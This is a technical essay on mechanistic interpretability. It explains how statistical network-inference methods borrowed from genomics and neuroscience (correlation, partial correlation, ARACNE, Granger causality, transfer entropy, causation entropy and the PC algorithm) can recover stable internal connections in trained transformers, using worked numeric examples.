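# Inferring Stable Internal Connections of Trained Neural Networks from Their Activations

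## What counts as a connection, and why infer one in a network whose weights are known

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit's output affects another, and anyone with a copy of the trained network can read them all. But reading the weights is not enough to tell which internal connections matter to the network's behaviour, or which ones keep mattering when the input changes. One proposal for identifying them is to borrow statistical methods from biology, where researchers who study genes and brains record the activity of many elements at once and infer how those elements influence each other. The same methods can be applied to the internal activity of an artificial network. The proposal belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain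 a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

### Units, layers, the residual stream and attention

A unit is any internal component that a researcher treats as a node, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a learned feature. Its activation is the number it produces for a given input. An attention head, however, produces a list of numbers, so the researcher has to condense the list or treat it as a block. Units sit in layers, and during one pass through the network a unit can influence only units in later layers.

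Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token position from layer to layer. That running vector is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

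$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer k add, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what that layer's block of ordinary neurons adds. The stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers.

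Attention heads move information from one token position to another. For each token, a head assigns shares to that token and the ones before it, then adds information from those positions in proportion to their shares. The shares come from comparing the vectors at those positions, so they can change from one input to the next even though the head's weights stay fixed.

### Three senses of connection

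A structural connection is a path with nonzero weight through the architecture from one unit to another. A functional connection is a statistical dependence between the activations of two units over some set of inputs. An effective connection is a causal influence of one unit on another, so changing the first unit's activation changes the second's.

An example with three units shows how these differ. Suppose A and B are in the same layer, and both have an activation of 1 at city names and 0 everywhere else. Unit C is in a later layer and computes C = 2A + gB, where g is a gate set by the rest of the network. (An attention head can act as such a gate, since its shares depend on the text.) The gate is 0 in statements and 1 in questions, and a researcher records only statements.

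Structurally, A and B each have a path to C but not to each other. Functionally, all three pairs are connected, because A, B and C rise and fall together with a correlation of exactly 1. The only effective connection is from A to C. Setting A to 0 at a city name lowers C from 2 to 0, while setting B to 0 leaves C at 2. The city name is a confounder, a common cause that makes A and B vary together although neither influences the other.

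When the inputs are questions instead, C reaches 3 at a city name. Setting B to 0 lowers C to 2, so B now has an effective connection to C, although no weight has changed. The correlations are still exactly 1.

| Pair | Structural | Functional | Effective, statements | Effective, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no | yes | no | no |
| A and C | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B and C | yes | yes | no | yes |

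Functional maps tend to be denser than effective ones, even without a confounder. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI*, a paper on brain scans, gives the simplest case, in which one node influences a second, the second influences a third, and all three become statistically dependent. In that paper's simulated network, nearly all the weak effective connections appeared as strong functional ones.

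The vocabulary comes from neuroscience, where "effective" has a slightly different meaning. In *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) define functional connectivity as statistical dependence and effective connectivity as the influence that one neural system exerts over another. In their account, effective connectivity always depends on an explicit model of hidden neuronal states, whose parameters the researcher fits to measurements. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* similarly defines it as the wiring plus a model of how each node behaves. In a trained network, the researcher can change activations directly and doesn't need such a model.

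A definition closer to that practice appears in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which concerns a simulated zebrafish brain. There the effective connection from unit j to unit i is a derivative, the sensitivity of i's next state to a small change in j's present one:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial a_i(t+1)}{\partial a_j(t)}$$

The paper averages this derivative over eleven probe states because it vanishes wherever a unit has saturated. The strength of an effective connection therefore depends on the activations at which it is measured.

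### Ablation and patching

To test for an effective connection, one intervenes: one sets an internal activation to a chosen value and measures what changes downstream. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list three common replacement values: zero, the unit's average over a dataset, and the value the unit takes on a different input. Replacement by zero or by the average is ablation, which removes the unit's contribution. Replacement by the value from another input is activation patching. (Usage varies. Cirillo and colleagues call the last of these "interchange ablation", and Barez and colleagues use "patching" for all three.)

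The procedure for patching takes three runs. Run the model on a second input and store the activations. Run it on the input of interest, x, and note the output. Then run it on x again, overwrite the activations of the chosen components S with the stored values $\tilde h_S$, and let everything after them recompute. The effect is a difference in some output metric M:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

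M is often a logit, the raw score a model gives to one possible answer, or the difference between two logits.

Cirillo and colleagues studied a transformer that classifies sounds. Given a recording of rain, the model assigned "vacuum cleaner" a logit of 0.002. When they replaced the output of the first layer's neuron block with its value from a vacuum-cleaner recording, the logit rose to 7.753, enough to flip the prediction. The formula gives this an effect of −7.751, which is negative because the patch raised the metric. The same patch in the second or third layer also flipped the prediction. A large effect therefore indicates that a component can carry the information, but other components may carry it too.

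Patching a unit changes what every later component receives from it. Suppose unit i feeds j directly and also feeds k, which in turn feeds j. A patch on i reaches j by both routes, and the measured effect mixes them. Path patching overwrites only the signal that travels along one edge, from i to j, and leaves k's input as it was. Barez and colleagues write its effect in the same form, with the edge in place of the component:

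$$s_{ij}(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde h_{e_{ij}}]})\big)$$

The formula gives the strength of the direct connection when M is j's own activation, and the importance of that connection to behaviour when M is the model's output. Researchers looking for a circuit, a subgraph of units and edges said to carry out a particular behaviour, usually want the importance.

### Why the weights do not settle the matter

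The simplest reason to infer connections in a network whose weights are known is that the weights show which parts of the network can influence others, but data is needed to find out which parts actually do.

Every layer adds to the same stream, so multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe the direct influence between the two layers, however far apart they are. But many connections have to share the stream's limited dimensions, and some virtual weights are by-products of that sharing. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the neurons below the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and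 computed its roughly 331 million virtual weights. The largest one leading directly from the token "IN" to the output raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, and it made the prediction worse whenever it affected the output.

Turner and colleagues then scored each virtual weight by its estimated effect on the model's output probabilities over some 537 million tokens. The "utions" weight had about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective weights from the same token. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the model's loss by about 0.01 nats, a small increase for a model with a training loss of about 3.33, and pruning by effect did far better overall than pruning by size. Like Turner and colleagues, I don't conclude from this that large weights are misleading, because the largest weights were the useful ones for a feature that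 responds to Chinese text. Tens of millions of helpful weights still remained, even though the model has only one layer.

Attention adds a second difficulty, since it makes influence depend on the input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the strength of an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on the prompt at hand and $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight that already includes that prompt's attention shares. An inactive source has no edges at all, and a new prompt brings a new graph. The method holds the attention shares fixed at their recorded values, so whatever a feature does by shifting attention drops out of the picture. In one example the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" shows hardly any influence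 on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention, which their graphs do not explain.

Then there is the choice of unit. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often prefer features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. An SAE is an auxiliary network that turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, h, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from the list:

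$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}h + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training the SAE minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$, an error term plus a penalty for using many features at once. Each entry of h is the activation of one SAE feature, a direction in activation space that often has a readable meaning. No weight in the original model connects a feature in layer 3 to a feature in layer 9. We can compute the direct route between them through the residual stream, but influence also passes through all the heads and neurons in between, and their combined effect is not linear.

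The last difficulty is the number of possible connections. Two layers with 4,096 features each have 16.8 million possible edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which allows hundreds of trillions of pairs. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, but the graph for a short prompt can still have millions of edges. Exact path patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, though gradient approximations reduce the computation.

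Measuring total effects takes fewer runs than this count suggests. Patching unit i and recording every later activation reveals all of i's total effects in one run, so 4,096 sources require 4,096 runs per prompt. Measuring direct edges brings the count back into the millions. The obvious objection to the whole proposal is that anyone able to intervene has less need of correlations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes observation-based methods, which leave the network unchanged, from intervention-based ones. The case for observation is mostly that it takes less compute. A single set of recordings covers every pair of units, and a researcher might use the resulting rough map to choose which few edges to patch. Whether the map is good enough for that needs to be tested.

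### What "stable" can mean

A stable connection is one that a researcher finds again, and the word is empty until one adds across what.

The mildest test of stability compares maps inferred from different samples. If one map comes from a thousand prompts and another from a different thousand of the same kind, the disagreement between them measures estimation noise. Comparing maps across conditions is a harder test. A condition is a setting under which one records activations, such as a task, a prompt format, a dataset or a deliberate perturbation. A connection that appears in one condition and vanishes in another is not necessarily an error. In the three-unit example, the effective connection from B to C exists in questions but not in statements, and a correct method should report that difference.

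Barez and colleagues offer a score for the narrow case of paraphrases. For the effects s of one intervention across several wordings of the same prompt, it is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[s]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

Identical effects score 1, effects of 3 and 1 score 0.8, and effects of 2 and −2 score 0 because they cancel. They also propose rerunning an interpretability method under different random seeds and averaging the agreement between the results. This checks the method and can be done without changing the model.

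Researchers can also compare connections across retrained copies of a network, which share an architecture but start training from different random weights. The hope is that similar features and circuits recur across tasks and models, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe as the universality hypothesis. These comparisons are difficult because neuron 17 in one copy has no reason to correspond to neuron 17 in another. The residual stream is even harder to compare because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that touch it, without changing the model's behaviour. A researcher therefore has to match units between copies before asking whether their connections agree, and a poor match looks the same as an unstable connection.

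None of these kinds of stability implies causation. The dependence between A and B holds in every sample and in both conditions, and it would probably persist after retraining because it comes from the text.

### The same problem without the wiring

Biologists who took up network inference started from the opposite situation, with plenty of activity data but no diagram of the connections. They could measure the expression of thousands of genes at once across many samples, but establishing in the laboratory which gene regulates which is slow because it is done pair by pair. So they looked for statistical signs of regulation in how expression varied across tissues, time points and deliberate disturbances.

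Neuroscientists had the same reasons to infer connections from activity. Mapping detailed wiring requires invasive experiments, which rules out human subjects. According to *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods*, the roundworm *C. elegans* was until recently the only adult organism whose complete wiring was known. Panagopoulos (2018), in *A Review of Network Inference Techniques for Neural Activation Time Series*, presents inference from recorded activity as the efficient alternative to arduous and costly experiments on real neural connections. Friston and colleagues trace the idea of effective connectivity to Gerstein and Perkel, who recorded several neurons at once in the 1960s. The term originally meant the simplest circuit diagram that would explain the observed responses.

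Some of the biologists' difficulties disappear in an artificial network. Coupling in the brain is largely reciprocal, which produces loops, whereas a single pass through a transformer has none, and the order of the layers gives the direction of any influence. Panagopoulos warns that imaging may miss neurons, but in a model every activation can be recorded, on as many inputs as needed. However, several of the methods borrowed from neuroscience rely on causes preceding their effects in a long recording, and a single pass provides only a short sequence of layers. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026) instead lines up each unit's activations over many samples into a vector, treats that vector as the counterpart of a brain region's time series, and scores each pair of units by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Cosine similarity does not subtract the average, so two units that are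 always positive will score well above zero even if they vary independently.

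## How the inference methods turn activations into a graph

All the inference methods start from a table of activations, with a row for each recorded input and a column for each unit. They score every pair of units and draw an edge where the score is high enough. They differ mainly in what they hold fixed while scoring a pair, which determines whether an indirect connection appears in the graph as a direct one.

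A small example makes the difference visible. Let a, b and c be units in three successive layers, with

$$b = 0.8\,a + 0.6\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad c = 0.8\,b + 0.6\,\varepsilon_2$$

where a, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The ε terms stand for everything else that feeds b and c. (A trained network normally produces the same activations whenever it runs on the same input, so this variation comes from the inputs.) Unit a influences c only through b, so the correct graph of direct connections is a→b→c. A method fails on this example if it also draws an edge between a and c.

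### Correlation and partial correlation

The correlation of two units is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

The researcher computes the correlation for every pair, keeps the pairs above a threshold, and gets an undirected graph. In the chain, each link has a correlation of 0.8, and the two ends correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A threshold of 0.5 therefore draws a false edge between the ends. A threshold of 0.7 would leave that edge out but would also lose every direct connection weaker than 0.7. In a larger network, some indirect routes will usually be stronger than some direct links.

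Partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two units after subtracting whatever a third unit predicts about each of them. For the ends of the chain, with b held fixed, it is

$$\rho_{ac|b} = \frac{\rho_{ac}-\rho_{ab}\,\rho_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ab}^2)(1-\rho_{bc}^2)}} = \frac{0.64-0.64}{0.36} = 0$$

The false edge disappears. The real link between a and b survives with a partial correlation of 0.62 given c.

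With more units, one can hold all the others fixed at once by inverting the covariance matrix. The inverse is the precision matrix, Θ, and the partial correlation of units i and j is $-\Theta_{ij}/\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\Theta_{jj}}$. For the chain it is

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0 \\ -2.22 & 4.56 & -2.22 \\ 0 & -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the zeros in the corners are the missing edge between a and c. Inversion becomes unreliable when there are nearly as many units as samples, and it fails outright when there are more. The graphical lasso still gives an answer in that case. It looks for the matrix that maximises

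$$\log\det\Theta - \mathrm{tr}(S\Theta) - \lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert_1$$

Here S is the covariance matrix of the sample, and the penalty λ pushes small entries to exactly zero. Panagopoulos, who applied the method to simulated recordings of neurons, suspects that this penalty helped because the networks had few connections. (CircuitLasso, a sparse-regression method for transformers, builds on the same idea.)

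Holding everything else fixed can also create false edges. Suppose two independent units u and v both feed a unit w = u + v + ε, where u, v and ε each have variance 1. The correlation between u and v is 0, but their partial correlation given w is −0.5, because once we know the sum, a high u makes a low v more likely. A graph of partial correlations therefore connects units that only share a target. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, point out that if every causal link leaves a statistical trace (the faithfulness assumption), such a graph contains all the true edges, but generally others too.

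### Mutual information and the weakest edge of a triangle

Correlation measures only linear dependence. If y = x² and x is symmetric around zero, their correlation is 0 even though x determines y. Mutual information captures any kind of dependence. Antonopoulos (2022), in *Network inference combining mutual information rate and statistical tests*, gives the usual formula:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

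The result is zero only when X and Y are independent, and it is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. For two Gaussian variables it reduces to $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, which gives 0.74 bits for each link of the chain and 0.38 bits between its ends. A graph of thresholded mutual information therefore has the same problem as a graph of correlations.

ARACNE is a method that biologists built to get around this in gene networks. As Margolin, Nemenman and colleagues, in *ARACNE*, describe it, the algorithm computes the mutual information of every pair of genes and discards the pairs that do no better than chance. It then goes through every triangle of connected genes and marks the weakest of the three edges for removal. It goes on using marked edges when it examines other triangles, so the order doesn't matter. The justification is the data processing inequality, a theorem that information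 cannot increase on its way through an intermediary:

$$I(a;c) \le \min\big(I(a;b),\, I(b;c)\big)$$

In the chain, ARACNE cuts the edge worth 0.38 bits and leaves the correct graph.

Margolin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the network exactly if the mutual information estimates contain no error, all interactions are pairwise, and the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops even if one ignores edge direction. The method can also work on networks that resemble trees only locally. *High-dimensional structure learning of binary pairwise Markov networks* (2019) recommends it for such networks, where the shortest path carries most of the information between two nodes.

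ARACNE can delete a real edge when all three connections in a triangle are real. Suppose a also feeds c directly, strongly enough to raise their correlation from 0.64 to 0.75 while the other two correlations stay at 0.8. The mutual information between a and c rises to 0.60 bits, which is still the lowest of the three, so ARACNE deletes the edge between them. Margolin and colleagues allow a tolerance that spares edges of nearly equal strength, but even at 15%, the top of the range they recommend, ARACNE would delete this edge. Partial correlation would keep it, with a value of 0.31. Such triangles are probably common in transformers, because the residual stream gives components in early layers a direct path to components in all later layers.

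ARACNE also misses the connections to a unit that responds only to a combination of signals. If a unit is active when exactly one of two independent signals is present, and each signal is present half the time, the unit shares no mutual information with either signal alone, so the first step discards both edges. Synergy measures, which score several sources together, are designed for such cases.

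### Granger causality and transfer entropy

None of the scores so far has a direction. Neuroscientists and economists get one from time, on the principle that a cause comes before its effect and helps to predict it. To measure Granger causality from X to Y, one fits two linear regressions. One predicts the next value of Y from Y's own past, and the other also uses the past of X. The score compares their errors:

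$$G_{X\to Y} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\text{error using the past of } Y\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\text{error using the pasts of } Y \text{ and } X\big)}$$

This requires time steps, so let each link in the chain take one: b at t+1 depends on a at t, and c at t+1 depends on b at t. Let a take a new random value at every step. Then b's past values don't help predict b, and the error variance is 1. Adding a's previous value to the prediction lowers the error variance to 0.36, so G = ln(1/0.36) = 1.02.

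The score from a to c depends on how many steps of history the researcher includes, because a signal takes two steps to get from a to c. With one step, a does not help predict c, and the score is correctly 0. With two steps, a's earlier value lowers the error variance for c to 0.59, and the false edge appears with a score of 0.53. Conditional Granger causality brings the score back to 0 by including the past of b in both regressions.

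Transfer entropy replaces the two regressions with a difference in uncertainty:

$$T_{X\to Y} = I\big(Y_{t+1};\, X_{\text{past}} \mid Y_{\text{past}}\big) = H\big(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\text{past}}\big) - H\big(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\text{past}}, X_{\text{past}}\big)$$

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The formula gives how much the past of X reduces uncertainty about the next value of Y, beyond what Y's own past does. It does not assume that the relationship is linear. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that Granger causality and transfer entropy are equal up to a factor of 2 for Gaussian data, and *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) extends the result to the conditional versions. In the chain, transfer entropy from a to b is 0.74 bits. From a to c, it is 0 bits with one step of history and 0.38 bits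 with two.

Using one step of history does not prevent false edges once the network branches. Suppose a also feeds a unit d, again at 0.8 and with a delay of one step. Both b and d then carry a's last value, so d helps predict what b will pass on to c. As a result, the transfer entropy from d to c is 0.22 bits, although neither influences the other. In *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014) derive the general result that, for linear Gaussian dynamics, one-step transfer entropy recovers a directed chain exactly but adds false edges between the branches of a directed tree.

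The size of a transfer entropy score is hard to interpret even for a real edge. *Deriving pairwise transfer entropy from network structure and motifs* (Novelli, Atay and colleagues, 2020) expands transfer entropy in a linear network in terms of the link weights. When coupling is weak, the score is about half the squared weight of the link. The next terms raise the score when the source has many inputs and lower it when the target does. In 10,000 simulated networks of 100 nodes where every link had a weight of 0.1, links out of well-connected nodes scored higher than links into them. Ranking edges by transfer entropy therefore tends to favour the outputs of hubs.

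Simple pairwise scores do about as well as elaborate ones when the signals are made of rare pulses, such as the spikes of biological neurons. For such signals, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction* that, to a close approximation, time-lagged mutual information is half the squared lagged correlation, and Granger causality and transfer entropy are sums of these quantities over the lags. They also argue that pairwise scores are enough to reconstruct such networks. Weak links would make this easier, because indirect connections would then score far lower than direct ones. If each link in a two-link chain has a correlation of 0.1, the ends correlate at only 0.01, and their mutual information is a hundredth of that of a single link, compared with about half in the example with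 0.8. SAE features are also inactive most of the time, so the result might carry over to them. But the proof for transfer entropy assumes that at most one pulse falls within the window of history, and a feature that stays active for several tokens in a row violates that assumption.

### Causation entropy, and the price of conditioning

Transfer entropy always holds the target's own past fixed and nothing else. Sun and colleagues let the researcher choose. Their causation entropy from j to i, given any set K of units, is

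$$C_{j\to i|K} = H\big(X^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid X^{(K)}_t\big) - H\big(X^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid X^{(K)}_t, X^{(j)}_t\big)$$

When K contains only i, this is one-step transfer entropy. When K contains all the direct causes of i, every other unit scores zero.

To find the direct causes, Sun and colleagues build K one unit at a time. The algorithm adds the unit with the highest score, recomputes all the scores with that unit held fixed, and repeats until no remaining unit contributes anything. It then removes every unit in K that scores zero given the rest. This second pass is necessary because a unit that reflects two causes at once can outscore each of them and be added early.

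For the target c in the branching example, b scores 0.74 bits, d scores 0.22, and a scores 0, so the algorithm adds b. With b held fixed, d's score drops to 0 and the search stops, leaving b as the only direct cause of c. Sun and colleagues prove that the procedure finds exactly the right causes in systems where each state depends only on the previous one, provided that every cause still gives information about its target whatever else is held fixed and that the entropies are known exactly.

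Conditioning weakens real edges as well as false ones. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, calculate by how much in linear systems. Let R be the target's response to a typical fluctuation of the source, relative to noise, and let ρ be the correlation between source and target at the same moment. With two variables, a standard form of Granger causality (the relative increase in error variance) equals

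$$F = R\,(1-\rho^2)$$

So a source that correlates with its target at 0.8 keeps only 36% of its score. When more variables are held fixed, the share of the source's variance that they jointly predict replaces ρ², and that share cannot shrink as variables are added. In scans of ten people's brains, each divided into 80 regions, Cattafesta and colleagues found that Granger causality was 39.4% lower than the response when they conditioned on the target alone, and 73.0% lower when they also conditioned on all the other regions.

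Dividing by 1 − ρ² undoes the suppression in the two-variable case, but the correction becomes unstable as ρ approaches 1, which is a concern in networks with redundant units. If two units correlate at 0.99, holding one fixed leaves about 2% of the other's variance, so both can look irrelevant.

Conditioning can also raise a score. Sun and colleagues give the example of a unit that adds two independent coin flips. Either coin alone provides half a bit of information about the sum, but it provides a full bit once the other coin is known. The ordering that Cattafesta and colleagues prove doesn't cover this effect, because they hold the noise at the level of the full model throughout.

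### What counts as time in a trained network

Granger causality and transfer entropy require a time series of each unit's activations. A recurrent network produces one because it updates the same units at every step and each state depends on the one before, but other trained networks have only substitutes for such a series.

Treating layers as time steps doesn't work for transfer entropy in a plain feedforward network, because each unit activates only once per input. The target, unit c, has no earlier value to condition on, so transfer entropy reduces to ordinary mutual information and gives the same false edge of 0.38 bits. The residual stream is a partial exception because each of its coordinates has a value at every layer. But the heads and neurons that write to the stream still have no past, and since every layer has different weights, a relation estimated between layers 3 and 4 may not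 hold between layers 4 and 5.

Token positions give a transformer much longer sequences. A researcher can record the same neuron at every token of a document and treat the result as a time series. However, the neuron's value at one token does not directly influence its value at the next, because both belong to the same layer. The two are correlated mostly because the text is. If a, b and c are neurons at the same token, their real connections have no time lag at all, and a method that looks one token back will miss them or pick up the continuity of the text instead. What does cross from one position to another in a single pass goes through attention. (When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of the next input, so late layers can also influence early layers one token later.)

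Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, define time as the order of the training samples. They record each neuron's output during training, convert it to 1 above a threshold and 0 below, and compute one-step transfer entropy between neurons in adjacent layers. They use this score to scale the weight updates, to speed up training. This definition of time is of little use for a trained network. With fixed weights and shuffled inputs, each input is independent of the next, so the one-step transfer entropy is zero for every pair of neurons, including a and b.

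Causation entropy adapts more easily because it doesn't require the target's own past. One can drop the time index and score a possible edge from a to c by the conditional mutual information I(c; a | K), where K is a set of units from layers before c. The score is correctly zero when K includes b. One still has to choose which units to put in K.

### The PC algorithm and what layer order adds

Constraint-based causal discovery answers that question by searching for a set that separates each pair. Its best-known method is the PC algorithm, which Kalisch and Bühlmann describe for Gaussian data:

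1. Connect every unit to every other.
2. Delete the edge between any two units that are uncorrelated.
3. For each remaining edge, test whether the two units are independent given one neighbour of either, then given two neighbours, and so on. Delete the edge as soon as a test finds independence, and remember the set that produced it.
4. Stop when no unit has enough neighbours left for a larger set.

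In the chain, all three pairs are correlated, so step 2 deletes no edges. Step 3 deletes the edge between a and c because they are independent given b. The edges a–b and b–c remain after every test.

A further stage assigns directions using the sets of units that were held fixed when edges were removed, as *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) explains. If two unconnected units share a neighbour that was not in the set separating them, both edges must point into that neighbour. For example, step 2 deletes the edge between u and v without holding w fixed, so the remaining edges must be u→w←v. The algorithm then applies further rules until it can direct no more edges, and *Pair-copula Bayesian networks* (2012) gives pseudocode for this loop. In the chain, b separated a from c, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a→b→c from c→b→a or a←b→c, and it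 leaves the edges undirected.

Layer order determines the direction of each edge, so a–b–c becomes a→b→c. It also rules out edges within a layer and identifies which units are downstream of an edge's target. Those units should not be held fixed when testing the edge, because holding them fixed can create false edges, as it did with w.

Layer order determines which way an edge would run, but it isn't evidence that the edge exists. A confounder can make a neuron in layer 2 and another in layer 5 vary together, and a method that uses layer order to direct correlations will draw an arrow from the first to the second whether or not one influences the other. Layer order also doesn't show whether an influence is direct.

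| Method | Real link a–b | False edge a–c | Direction of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.64, drawn | none |
| Partial correlation | 0.62 | 0, removed | none |
| Mutual information | 0.74 bits | 0.38 bits, drawn | none |
| ARACNE | kept | removed as weakest of the triangle | none |
| Granger causality, one step | 1.02 | 0, not drawn | from time |
| Granger causality, two steps | 1.02 | 0.53, drawn | from time |
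| Transfer entropy, one step | 0.74 bits | 0, not drawn | from time |
| Transfer entropy, two steps | 0.74 bits | 0.38 bits, drawn | from time |
| Causation entropy given direct causes | 0.74 bits | 0, removed | from time or layer order |
| PC algorithm | kept | removed | partial, completed by layer order |

The search for separating sets can be very slow. Kalisch and Bühlmann bound the number of operations by roughly $p^q$, where p is the number of units and q is the largest number of neighbours of any unit. In the worst case, the search is feasible for a network with many units only when q is no more than about 3, although they report that q can be as high as 30 in easier cases. A unit in a transformer can receive direct input from thousands of others, so the method depends on most of those inputs being negligible.

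### Sample size, multiple testing and biased entropies

The zeros in the table are for the case where the probabilities are known exactly. With a finite sample, no score is exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide which scores are too large to be due to chance.

For correlations and partial correlations of Gaussian data there is a standard test. One transforms the estimate r into $Z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ and keeps the edge if

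$$\sqrt{n-|K|-3}\;|Z| > \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)$$

where n is the number of samples, |K| the number of units held fixed, α the accepted rate of false positives per test, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Each unit in K costs the equivalent of one sample. Holding 4,000 units fixed therefore uses up 4,000 samples before the test has any power at all.

The number of pairs is a bigger problem. Two layers of 4,096 features have 16.8 million possible edges between them, and about 840,000 of these would pass by chance at α = 0.05 even if every feature were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.19 with 1,000 samples, or 0.06 with 10,000. Antonopoulos uses a more lenient rule that controls the expected share of false edges among those accepted (the false discovery rate).

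Recording more inputs from a trained network is easy and makes weaker correlations detectable. With a million samples, the Bonferroni threshold for a correlation falls to about 0.006, and a great many pairs would pass because few units in a network are perfectly independent. A significance test then does little to identify the edges worth having, so the researcher also needs a threshold on correlation strength.

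The PC algorithm runs many tests on each pair of units and keeps an edge only if it passes all of them. Mistakenly deleting an edge also removes a unit from the neighbourhoods used in later tests. Kalisch and Bühlmann simulated networks of 30 nodes and ran the algorithm at its strictest setting. From 20 samples it found about 7% of the true edges, and 80% of the edges it drew were correct. From 5,000 samples it found about 25%, with a little over 70% correct. On networks of 10 nodes, with 50 samples, it found 57% of the true edges and 91% of the edges it drew were correct, while a rival method found 85% of the true edges with 71% correct. The algorithm's output is therefore better suited to picking out a few probable edges than to ruling edges out.

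Entropy-based scores are biased as well as noisy. Mutual information is never negative, so an estimate for two independent units almost always comes out above zero. A common method divides each unit's range into bins and counts samples, which Antonopoulos notes tends to give values that are too high. By a standard approximation, ten bins per unit and 10,000 samples add about 0.006 bits to the mutual information of two independent units. That is small compared with the 0.74 bits of a link in the chain, but a link with a correlation of 0.1 has only 0.007 bits. Holding a third unit fixed, also in ten bins, multiplies the bias by about ten. Margolin and colleagues estimate that for gene data, about 100 samples are enough to describe a pair, while a triple takes about ten times as many.

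The usual way to check whether a score could be due to chance is to shuffle one unit's recorded values, which destroys any dependence on the other unit, and recompute the score. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores expected by chance. Margolin and colleagues did this for 100,000 gene pairs and extrapolated the tail of the distribution to reach the very small probabilities that a Bonferroni correction requires. They also found that the ranking of mutual information values is much more stable than the values themselves, because pairs with similar values have similar biases. ARACNE's pruning step uses only the ranking.

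Shuffling works less well for conditional scores. Sun and colleagues permute only the source, which breaks its dependence on the units in K as well as on the target. The test therefore compares the score with what a completely unrelated source would get, when it should use a source related to the target only through K.

Language model activations cause two further problems for these tests. Neighbouring tokens in a document resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from ten documents contain much less information than 10,000 tokens from separate documents. Shuffling single tokens therefore underestimates the values that arise by chance, and shuffling whole documents is safer. The Gaussian test also assumes a distribution that SAE features don't have, since most of their values are exactly zero. *Pair-copula Bayesian networks* transforms each variable to a normal distribution before testing, but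 no such transformation can spread out thousands of identical zeros.

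## Theory: what recorded activations cannot settle

Recording more inputs reduces sampling error, but even unlimited recordings would leave some questions about connections open. Two different sets of connections can produce exactly the same activations on every input in the data, in which case no statistic computed from those activations can distinguish them. Causal discovery methods rule out most of these cases by assumption, but a trained network violates several of the assumptions.

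### What causal discovery assumes

Causal discovery models a system as a directed graph without loops, in which every variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise. Once a variable's direct causes are known, the other variables upstream don't help predict it. In the chain a→b→c, for example, a doesn't help predict c once b is known. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) points out that this property, called the causal Markov condition, holds by construction in such a model.

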